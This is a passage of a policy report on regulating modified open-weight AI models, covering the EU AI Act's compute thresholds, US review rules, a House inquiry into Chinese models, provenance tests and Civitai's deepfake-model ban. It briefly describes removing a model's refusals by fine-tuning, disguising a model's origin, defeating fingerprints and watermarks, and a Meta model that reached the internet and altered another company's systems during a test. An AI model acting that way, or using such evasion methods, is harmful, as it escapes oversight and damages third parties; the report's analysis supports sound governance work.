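Yet 100 million tokens is more than enough to change a model's values. Perplexity selected 40,000 prompts to change DeepSeek R1's political answers. If each training example ran to 2,500 tokens, a fairly generous guess, the set totaled 100 million. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on nearly 15 trillion tokens, so Perplexity was probably about as far below the threshold as the company in the example. The Qwen experiment, with its 30 censored answers, was even further below, and compressing a model may involve no training.

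If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if it doesn't. For the 70-billion-weight model, training on about 79 billion tokens would reach the lower threshold. The threshold for people who build on a model can thus fall by a factor of about 60 because its developer didn't disclose how much computing power it used. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would still fall short by a factor of about 800.

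Few companies come close to the one-third threshold, but Cursor seems to have far exceeded it. The company estimated that its own training accounted for three-quarters of the computing power used to create Composer 2. If that is right, Cursor used three times as much computing power as the original model's training, or nine times the threshold, and would be the provider of Composer 2 in the EU.

When the Commission checks a model against the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it also counts the computing power that went into any weights the developer started from. A company that used another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the 70-billion-weight model would bring the total to 10^25, and any further computation would give the company the duties that come with systemic risk.

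### What counts as a significant change

The one-third threshold is only indicative, the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who removed the safeguards from a model with systemic risk had changed that risk significantly, even if the fine-tuning took only an afternoon. The modifier could fairly reply that the Commission, in its published answers to common questions, tells developers they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computing power.

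This test is harder to apply to changes in a model's values. A chatbot that starts to flatter its users, or to avoid questions about Taiwan, is no more general or capable than before. Such a change would count only if it affected systemic risk, which the Act defines broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. But only the most advanced models have systemic risk in the legal sense. For the 70-billion-weight model in the example, a change of values alone would probably never make whoever modified it a provider.

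The Commission has good reasons for setting a high threshold. It wants most developers to build on existing models without much paperwork, and it admits that few modifications meet the criterion today. Using a proportion avoids penalising people who work on small models, since fine-tuning a smaller model on the same data takes less computing power. The Commission also argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect systemic risk. This suggests that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, at least for models with systemic risk. For other models, the guidelines don't assign that responsibility to anyone.

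A lower threshold would also achieve less than it seems, because a modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and the open-source exemption can remove even that. Perplexity released R1 1776 under the MIT licence. If the Commission had treated the company as the model's provider, it would have had to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its fine-tuning data. The summary might have helped researchers, but no official would have had to check the model's answers about China or any other subject.

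### Rules for products built on a derivative

Companies that use a derivative in a product have other duties, because the Act regulates AI systems as well as models. A system is the finished product, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. Since August 2026, companies have had to inform users that a chatbot is an AI. The Act also bans systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. These rules apply no matter how little the company changed the model.

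The AI Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as users.

National authorities enforce most of these rules. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, handles a system only if the same company provides both the system and the model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A firm that puts a lightly modified Qwen model into its own chatbot will therefore usually answer to a national authority. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their point of contact, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The same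 report notes that lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and that a ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images applies from 2 December 2026.

These product rules come closest to overseeing how a derivative behaves, since they apply to the service people use. But a company can obey all of them and still offer a chatbot that flatters its users or leans towards one political party, as long as it doesn't manipulate them harmfully.

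### The first months of enforcement

The Commission can demand documents from a provider, require access to its models and test them. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for answering a request misleadingly or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

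In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where those discussions aren't enough. Before ordering a company to act, the Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

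The AI Office has a small staff for the task. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who put the staff at 145, including 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone has about 39 known derivatives for each person on those two teams. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems the right priority for severe dangers, but it leaves ordinary derivatives to the national authorities.

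On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A request is a preliminary step that may lead to an investigation.

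The Commission didn't name the recipients, but it's quite likely that they included a developer of open-weight models. Cornelißen cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office. Several Chinese developers would also have been obvious targets, because they seem to have ignored the duty to publish a training-data summary, which applies even to open-source models. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published five days after enforcement began, found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and listed DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot among the companies without one.

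The publicly known follow-up has instead concerned safety incidents involving models that companies were running themselves. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their practices (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This covers DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 and the first Kimi K2. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the cut-off, so its duties for that model applied immediately.

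The EU can also test open-weight models without a formal request. In October 2026, *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) reported that the EU was testing Chinese models to assess their capabilities and limits as part of its cybersecurity work.

Anyone can use the AI Office's complaint tool to report a suspected breach, but only by providers of the AI systems the office supervises, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that build systems on AI models have a separate channel for complaints about the models themselves. Employees and others who work with a provider can use a whistleblower tool. A member of the public who noticed that a small company's chatbot dodged questions about Tiananmen would have to complain to a national authority, and would first need to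 find a rule that the chatbot had broken.

### What a recall could mean

On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The company running a hosted model would switch it off for users in Europe. It's much less clear what would happen to weights that people have already copied.

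The Act defines a recall only for AI systems, as a measure meant to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. The guidelines mention recalling a model but don't explain how that would work for a file on someone else's computer. The provider could delete the files from its page, close its service and ask hosting sites and commercial sellers to do the same. It could also write to anyone whose address it had.

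If the Commission recalled an open-weight model, the provider could not make people comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which grants an irrevocable copyright licence, so it could not withdraw users' right to run the model. Meta can end a Llama licence if the user breaks its terms, but a recall alone does not put the user in breach.

Under the Act, a recall order goes to the model's provider, and hosting the files doesn't make a site a provider. The Commission would need another law, or the site's cooperation, to get the files taken down. Large sites and sellers would probably cooperate. That would end most European use of a model as large as Kimi K3, but it would reduce use of gpt-oss-20b much less, because that model runs on many laptops. In both cases the Commission could check only that sellers had stopped offering the model.

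Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model using less than a third of the computing power used to train the original does not become a new provider to whom the Commission could address an order. The original developer didn't publish the modified model and may not know that it exists. A recall of the original might formally cover modified versions, but enforcing it would require finding them.

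### California's alternative

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made original developers responsible for most derivatives of very large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep these models and their derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

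Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have taken over the developer's duties only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. For the smallest models the bill would have covered, that is 30% of the original computing power, very close to the Commission's third. The main difference is that below the threshold, SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for the risks of a lightly modified copy, while the EU guidelines only imply this responsibility, and only for models with systemic risk.

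Supporters of open models objected that no developer can take responsibility for what others do with its weights. The bill partly allowed for this by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. The duty would therefore have had most of its effect before release, by making developers test how easily others could turn a model to harmful uses and perhaps by persuading some not to publish their weights. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission can also designate smaller models.

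### Proposals for regulating downstream developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three approaches: regulating the people who modify models, making the original developers guard against harmful modifications, or passing no new rules and relying on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law. The researchers work at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

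Each approach has a weakness. Direct regulation would burden thousands of small developers, many of whom might ignore it or not understand the model well enough to comply. Rules for original developers are easier to enforce, but many possible measures, such as monitoring how customers fine-tune a model, are impractical once the weights are public. Liability law applies only after someone has suffered harm and can prove who caused it. Voluntary guidance won't stop anyone who intends to do harm.

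Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and with duties on original developers, who should have to consider likely modifications when they assess a model's risks. They would delay direct regulation until evidence shows that modified models cause enough harm to justify it. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of such harm, though they suspect this is partly because harm is hard to trace to a particular modification.

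The paper proposes that if governments do regulate modifiers, they use a test that relies much less on computing power. The test would apply only to people who modify a model that is already regulated. If they knowingly altered its safeguards significantly, or had other reasons to believe that the change could create unacceptable risk, they would have to register with a regulator and show either that the change was safe enough or that they had dealt with the danger.

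Unlike the one-third rule, this would cover someone who spends $100 on removing a powerful model's refusals. The cost of a modification is generally a poor guide to its effect. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, while most of the improvements studied raised a model's scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

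But the test depends on knowledge, so someone who weakened a model's safety training by accident would have no duties unless something had warned them. It also requires someone to decide which trained behaviours are safeguards. Chinese regulators regarded DeepSeek's refusals on Chinese politics as a safeguard, and a careless definition would have required Perplexity to register for removing them. A European law could avoid this by listing the dangers it covers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It would then not cover most other changes to a model's values. That may be the right result for private copies, but users of a popular product built on such a modified model would still have no public standard for its defaults.

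## The United States in 2026: an exempted review and a search for hidden derivatives

In the summer of 2026, as the European Commission prepared to enforce the AI Act, the US government set up its own review of the most advanced new models. According to press reports, the review exempts open-weight models. In November, two committees of the House of Representatives reported that American companies already use many Chinese open-weight models, often inside products that don't name them.

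### What the federal review examines

President Trump signed the executive order behind the review on 2 June 2026. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models can then give the government and a group of "trusted partners" access for up to 30 days before public release.

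The review therefore looks for one kind of danger. A model could pass it and still flatter its users or dodge questions about Taiwan.

Taking part is voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval for AI models. But companies may find it hard to refuse in practice, since in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two of its best models offline. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University cited in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), calls the arrangement "soft compliance". She argues that once the White House decides a model threatens national security, its developer has no real room to say no.

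Officials presented the finished framework to AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. In the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) reported that the government would ask to review only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Open-weight models from American companies such as Nvidia are exempt. Chinese open-weight models would also go untested, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 观察者网 in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that open models could face review later if their abilities increase sharply.

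All these accounts rely on unnamed people, because the government has not published the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for it on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government told the organisation that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

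Officials have decent reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. It's harder to see why the public can't know which models the review covers, who decides and what happens to a model that does badly. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the big companies know rules that many of their smaller competitors don't.

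### The argument over the exemption

One argument for exempting open models is that a safety test would be pointless. Anyone who wants to misuse an open model can first remove its safeguards, sometimes in minutes, so the government would have tested a model that its most dangerous users never run. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for instance by fine-tuning them, and argues that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out.

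That reply is a little weak, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect what its customers are doing and close their accounts. A better reply is that the federal review measures hacking ability, and removing a model's refusals mostly exposes abilities it already has. Testers could remove the refusals themselves, much as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might. Officials would then have a fair idea of what the most dangerous early derivatives could do, although later training or better tools might add to those abilities.

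Another reason to review open models before release is that the developer controls every copy only until then. NIST can download and test an open model afterwards without asking anyone, as it has done with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, but by then it can only warn people.

MacCarthy points to Meta as an example of the odd results this could produce. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, Meta could avoid review by choosing the kind of release it can't take back. (Ramkumar's sources thought Meta's models might fall outside the review anyway, because they were not among the most capable.)

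The other main argument concerns competition with China. On 24 July, while rumours spread that the administration might restrict open models, a group of American companies published a letter defending them. Chow (2026) quotes the letter's warning against restrictions that "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. The argument is that if American open models became slower or more expensive to release, users would turn to Chinese ones, which already dominate the field.

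观察者网 counted 25 companies and institutions behind the letter, including Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Google, xAI and Anthropic did not sign. These positions fit the companies' interests. Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Anthropic's chief executive wants compulsory government testing of both open and closed models. The companies' interests are a reason to consider the arguments rather than who signed.

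MacCarthy agrees with the signatories that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks their campaign "overshot its mark", because a safety test isn't a ban. A 30-day wait would put developers at some disadvantage, since a Chinese competitor could publish a similar model in the meantime. But if the threshold is state-of-the-art hacking ability, very few open models would reach it, and most small developers would never have to wait. The competition argument is much stronger against a review of every open model than against a review of the two or three most capable.

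It would also be weaker if Chinese models had to pass the same review. MacCarthy proposes making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the US market for every model, including foreign ones, and banning those that fail. Critics object that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans from using them. MacCarthy answers that most people download weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and an American ban could cover both. A ban would work much better for Kimi K3 than for a model small enough to run on a laptop. MacCarthy accepts that services outside US jurisdiction would remain a problem, and hopes that China and the United States can cooperate on specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

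### Whether publishing weights is speech

A compulsory review might also conflict with the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to stop people from publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime either way.

American courts have faced a similar question about software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to put encryption programs on his website despite export rules. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also recognised that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, which gives the government more room to regulate code than to regulate a newspaper.

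Weights are a harder case than source code, and a court could reasonably rule either way. A programmer can read source code, but nobody can learn what a developer thought by reading several billion numbers. On the other hand, developers make many choices about what a model will say, and researchers publish weights partly to share their results.

If weights are speech, a law requiring permission before publication would be a prior restraint, which courts treat with particular suspicion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set conditions for such systems. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To block a film, the censor must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. Other decisions require clear standards so that officials can't refuse permission arbitrarily.

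A licensing regime for weights that followed these rules would need a published description of the dangers it covered and a firm deadline, perhaps the same 30 days. The agency would have to persuade a judge before blocking a release for longer. The present review's secret threshold would make these conditions hard to meet, though it may not have to meet them as long as it is genuinely voluntary.

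What the regime tests for also matters. A rule about hacking ability concerns what a model can do, but a rule against repeating the Chinese government's talking points would single out a viewpoint, which courts hardly ever allow. A model's foreign origin wouldn't necessarily help the government, because Americans have a right to receive ideas from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it in writing.

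An American regulator therefore has much less freedom to set compulsory standards for a model's political defaults than for its ability to break into computers. It can still test those defaults and publish the results, and the government can decide which models its own agencies buy.

### The House inquiry into Chinese models

The House inquiry began in April 2026, after it emerged that Cursor had built its programming model on Moonshot's Kimi without saying so. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) sets out the two chairmen's concerns about the growing use of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. Andrew Garbarino chairs the Homeland Security committee, and John Moolenaar chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere,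 which makes Cursor, and in July to the food delivery company DoorDash.

All three companies handed over documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees also reviewed written answers and internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, and spoke privately with federal agencies, businesses and academics. They published their 50-page report on 20 November.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises disclosures by Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had put 25 Chinese model families into use, each costing at least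 $5,000 in computing and operation. It estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

Few people who chat with Airbnb's assistant can know that it runs on Qwen. Government statistics wouldn't reveal such use either, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contracts with them. Since the models run on American servers, little or no data flows to China for anyone to notice. The committees concluded that Chinese models are already widely used but that much of the use is hard to track. In their foreword to the House Committee on Homeland Security report, the chairmen write that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without disclosing its origin.

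Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) mentions only one measure of overall use from the report, Chinese models' 41% share of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models. Download counts are a poor guide to use, for the reasons Lambert and Brand give. The three companies are also not a representative sample, and the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive".

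Even the two congressional committees relied partly on public information to find these companies. An independent developer had already identified the model behind Composer 2. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) reports that the letter to DoorDash cited a post on X by one of the company's founders.

### A political document

The two chairmen, both Republicans, are openly critical of China. Their announcement, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". It compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to "rip and replace", and warns that the models' developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically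 driven.

Despite this, the facts about Airbnb and DoorDash are fairly solid, because they come from the companies, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese models. The conclusions the report draws from those facts are less reliable. The chairmen write that each derivative carries "the original model's training and behavior", but the evidence is mixed. Perplexity removed most of R1's political refusals, while other companies' models kept some of Qwen's positions. Someone would have to test whether Airbnb's assistant has inherited anything from Qwen that matters to guests.

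The report does cite tests suggesting that a political default can affect ordinary work. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company that checked such a model only with neutral programming tasks would have missed this. The committees similarly conclude that these models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

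The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of them. The chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. One group of recommendations has the heading "Know What Is Running". The report also proposes a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials" to make models easier to trace.

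The second idea comes from software security. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that when someone discovers a flaw in one of them, every company using the program can see whether it is affected. An AI version would name the models behind a product and say where they came from. Its value depends on whether an inspector can check what a company has written down.

### How to identify a model's parent

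An inspector who doubts a company's account of its model can look for evidence in the weights or the output. The available tests need very different kinds of access.

| Test | What the inspector needs | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The files of both models | Usually still works |
| Comparing outputs | The ability to put many questions to both models | Gets weaker as training changes the answers |
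| Planted fingerprint | The developer's secret prompts and access to the suspected model | Often survives light training; heavy training or deliberate removal can erase it |
| Watermark | A sample of text and the means to detect the pattern | Tends to fade if the developer trained it into the weights |

Comparing weights gives the strongest evidence that one model was derived from another. Developers normally start training a new model from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they learned from the same text. A derivative starts from its parent's weights, and fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so an inspector can measure how closely the two sets match. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its internal units, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, but a careful inspector can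 undo the reordering before comparing them.

Comparing weights can't detect distillation. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version of R1 learned its way of reasoning from R1's output, but the test should trace it to Meta because it began as a Llama model. The test also requires the company's model files, which few companies would hand over voluntarily, so a public body would need a legal power to demand them.

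Anyone with access to a product can compare its model with another by giving both the same few thousand unfinished sentences and counting how often they choose the same next word. All good models will complete "The capital of France is" in the same way, so the count has to be compared with the agreement between models known to be unrelated. A researcher could have tried this on Composer 2 without Cursor's permission. But a product's system prompt and filters alter its answers, and models that learned from the same data can resemble each other without being related.

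Even a mediocre test is quite useful when a company has declared its base model, but false matches become a serious problem when the inspector doesn't know which model to look for. Suppose a test wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs. An inspector who compares one product with each of the roughly 1,500 open models that Lambert and Brand track should expect about 15 false matches. If the company has named its base model, the inspector needs only one comparison, with a 1% chance of confirming a false claim.

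A developer can fingerprint a model before release by training it to give a fixed, odd reply to a secret, nonsensical prompt that no ordinary user would type. If a product gives that reply, it almost certainly contains the model. An inspector needs only to send the prompt, but has to get it from the developer, so an American agency looking for Qwen would depend on Alibaba's help. Nobody can add a fingerprint to copies already in circulation. Once the prompt leaks, a company running a derivative can block it or train the model to ignore it.

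Watermarks mark the text instead of the model. In a common design, the software that runs the model uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves, "green" and "red", with a new division at each step, and makes green words slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words. Ordinary text should be about half green. For a text of *n* words with *g* green ones, the usual measure of surprise is

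z = (g − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

If 130 of a text's 200 words are green, z = 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. The chance of a count that high in unmarked text is well below one in 10,000.

Watermarking works well for a company that runs its own model, but a person who runs open weights can use software that doesn't add the watermark. Developers can try to train the pattern into the weights, but later fine-tuning tends to gradually remove it. Even a watermark that survives shows only which model family probably produced a text, and rewriting the text can destroy the watermark.

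### What an inventory would let a public body see

A mandatory inventory would let regulators see which companies use which models. When Rager and colleagues found that compressing R1 1776 had brought back its political refusals, they could tell Perplexity but not the other companies running compressed copies. With an inventory, a regulator could have written to all of them. It could also have identified the most widely used base models and tested those first.

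The inventory would show where a derivative is running, but not how it behaves. It could list Airbnb's use of a fine-tuned Qwen model for customer support without showing whether the assistant treats all guests fairly. To check that, the regulator would need conversation records or permission to test the assistant, and a public standard for its answers. This kind of access is possible, since the House inquiry obtained internal evaluation records from companies, but that inquiry took seven months and covered three companies.

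Many derivatives would never appear on the list. People who run models at home would have no reason to file an inventory, and criminals would not file one. Foreign companies that serve Americans over the internet might ignore the rule. A company may also not know what to declare. If its chatbot supplier built on a mislabelled model, the company will unknowingly copy the mistake into its own inventory.

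A minimum size would leave out other models. DoorDash counted a model as in "non-trivial" use only if it cost at least $5,000 to run, which sensibly keeps engineers' brief experiments off the list. But running cost is a poor guide to a model's effects, because a small model can answer a great many questions for $5,000. A threshold based on the number of people affected, or on the kind of decision the model makes, would suit public oversight better, though companies would find it harder to apply.

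An inventory could work reasonably well for large American companies. They have contracts, auditors and lawyers, and a false declaration would expose them to penalties. Each year, an inspector could pick a few companies at random and compare their models' weights with those of the declared parent models. These companies also serve a large share of the public, so an inventory that missed every hobbyist could still cover most of the conversations that Americans have with open-weight models.

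The committees' other proposals could undermine this. A supplier that would lose its federal contracts for naming a Chinese base model has a strong reason to hide it, and the weaker tests might not catch it. An inventory intended mainly to keep Chinese models out would also give officials little information about American ones. A fault in Llama or gpt-oss can spread through derivatives just as a fault in Qwen can, so a list meant to protect users should include base models from every country.

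## Deepfake models removed from Civitai and found again on Hugging Face

A hosting platform can remove a derivative model from its own site without a court order or the developer's help. In May 2025 Civitai, the most active site for sharing image-generation models, removed every model made to imitate a real person. Researchers had already counted those models, and within two months a reporter looked for them on other sites, so the ban is a useful natural test of what removal by one platform can achieve.

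### What Civitai hosted before the ban

A deepfake is a synthetic image or video of an identifiable person that looks authentic. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a University of Oxford study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), collected the records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". It found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Uploaders had also tagged 4,998 of these models "sexy". Not all of the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

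The Oxford team relied on uploaders' tags, so the count includes some mistakes and misses some models. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so they can't say how many of the models produce sexual or convincing pictures. The download figure is also a poor measure of how many images people made, because someone who downloads a model once can make thousands.

The researchers' best-known finding, that 96% of deepfake models target women, comes from a smaller sample. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for versions of two popular open-weight image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, excluded those that few people used, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. They found 2,083 that imitated identifiable people, 2,008 of whom appeared to be women. Nobody has labelled all 34,439 deepfake models, but the share is probably similar, since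 women were the subjects of 97 of the 100 most downloaded.

In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) of the University of Zurich reached a similar total using a different method. They used Civitai's "person of interest" flag, which had marked 33,804 files by January 2025, and could identify 8,243 different people, most often actors.

Civitai's rules already banned sexual or suggestive images of real people, but they allowed models that imitate real people as long as the example pictures were decent. People downloaded the models and made sexual images on their own machines, according to Maiberg's reporting in the online groups that trade them (*Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 2025). Civitai could therefore enforce its rule across its site without affecting the main harm.

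### Why these derivatives are cheap

Of the models tagged "Celebrity", 80% were low-rank adaptations (LoRAs) rather than complete models. A LoRA is a small add-on file, or adapter, that changes how a base model behaves when someone loads the two together.

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA training leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to them, which it stores as the product of two much smaller grids of numbers. For a layer with *m* inputs and *n* outputs, the saving is

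*m* × *n* weights → *r* × (*m* + *n*) weights

where *r*, the rank, sets how detailed the correction can be. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. At rank 16, its correction has 16 × 2,000, or 32,000, which is 3.2% as many. Rank 16 was the commonest setting among 63,288 image adapters that Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, surveyed on a large hosting platform.

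The resulting adapter is a file of a few megabytes that is easy to copy, rename and store. The base model can already generate images of people, so the adapter only has to add one face, and some creators needed as few as 20 photographs. Training an adapter takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the base model, far below the one-third threshold at which the European Commission would treat the adapter's maker as a provider.

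A small group did much of the uploading. One account had posted 975 of the "Celebrity" models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one.

### How payment companies forced the change

In early May 2025 Civitai banned some kinds of adult content and tightened its rules on depicting real people because its card payment processor had asked it to. According to Maiberg, the changes weren't enough, and the processor cut the site off. From 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz, the site's currency, by card, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

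Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the removal of all models and images of real people. Civitai called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited the EU AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law on intimate images that President Trump had signed that week. Those laws may have influenced the payment companies, but the American law's requirements for platforms concern images and did not apply for another year. Civitai had to finish the change within a week, so the need to take card payments seems the better explanation.

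The new rule covered any depiction of a real person, not just sexually abusive ones. It applied even to a film character drawn to look like the actor, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. The deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have wanted for satire. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which could allow some likenesses to return.

Maiberg had been reporting on the problem since 2023, but a payment company achieved within weeks what that publicity had not. Payment companies can also put pressure on the sites users move to. Many Civitai users moved to a rival, Tensor.Art, which "temporarily" restricted celebrity models in July 2025 under the same kind of pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. This was hardly public oversight, because Civitai never named the processor, the public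 had no say in its standard, and creators of harmless models had no public body to appeal to. The pressure also works only on sites that need to take payments, which a free archive does not.

### The copies on Hugging Face

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to a count by Wagner and Cetinic reported in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 50% more than they had found in January. Uploads had been growing quickly, with almost 2,400 new "Celebrity" models in December 2024, and Civitai's ban also covered models that nobody had flagged.

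Volunteers had started copying models as soon as the payment trouble began. By July they had put more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, many under names such as "LORA" or "Test model". Someone searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not have found a model of her uploaded under such a name, and a moderator reading its page could not have told what the model was.

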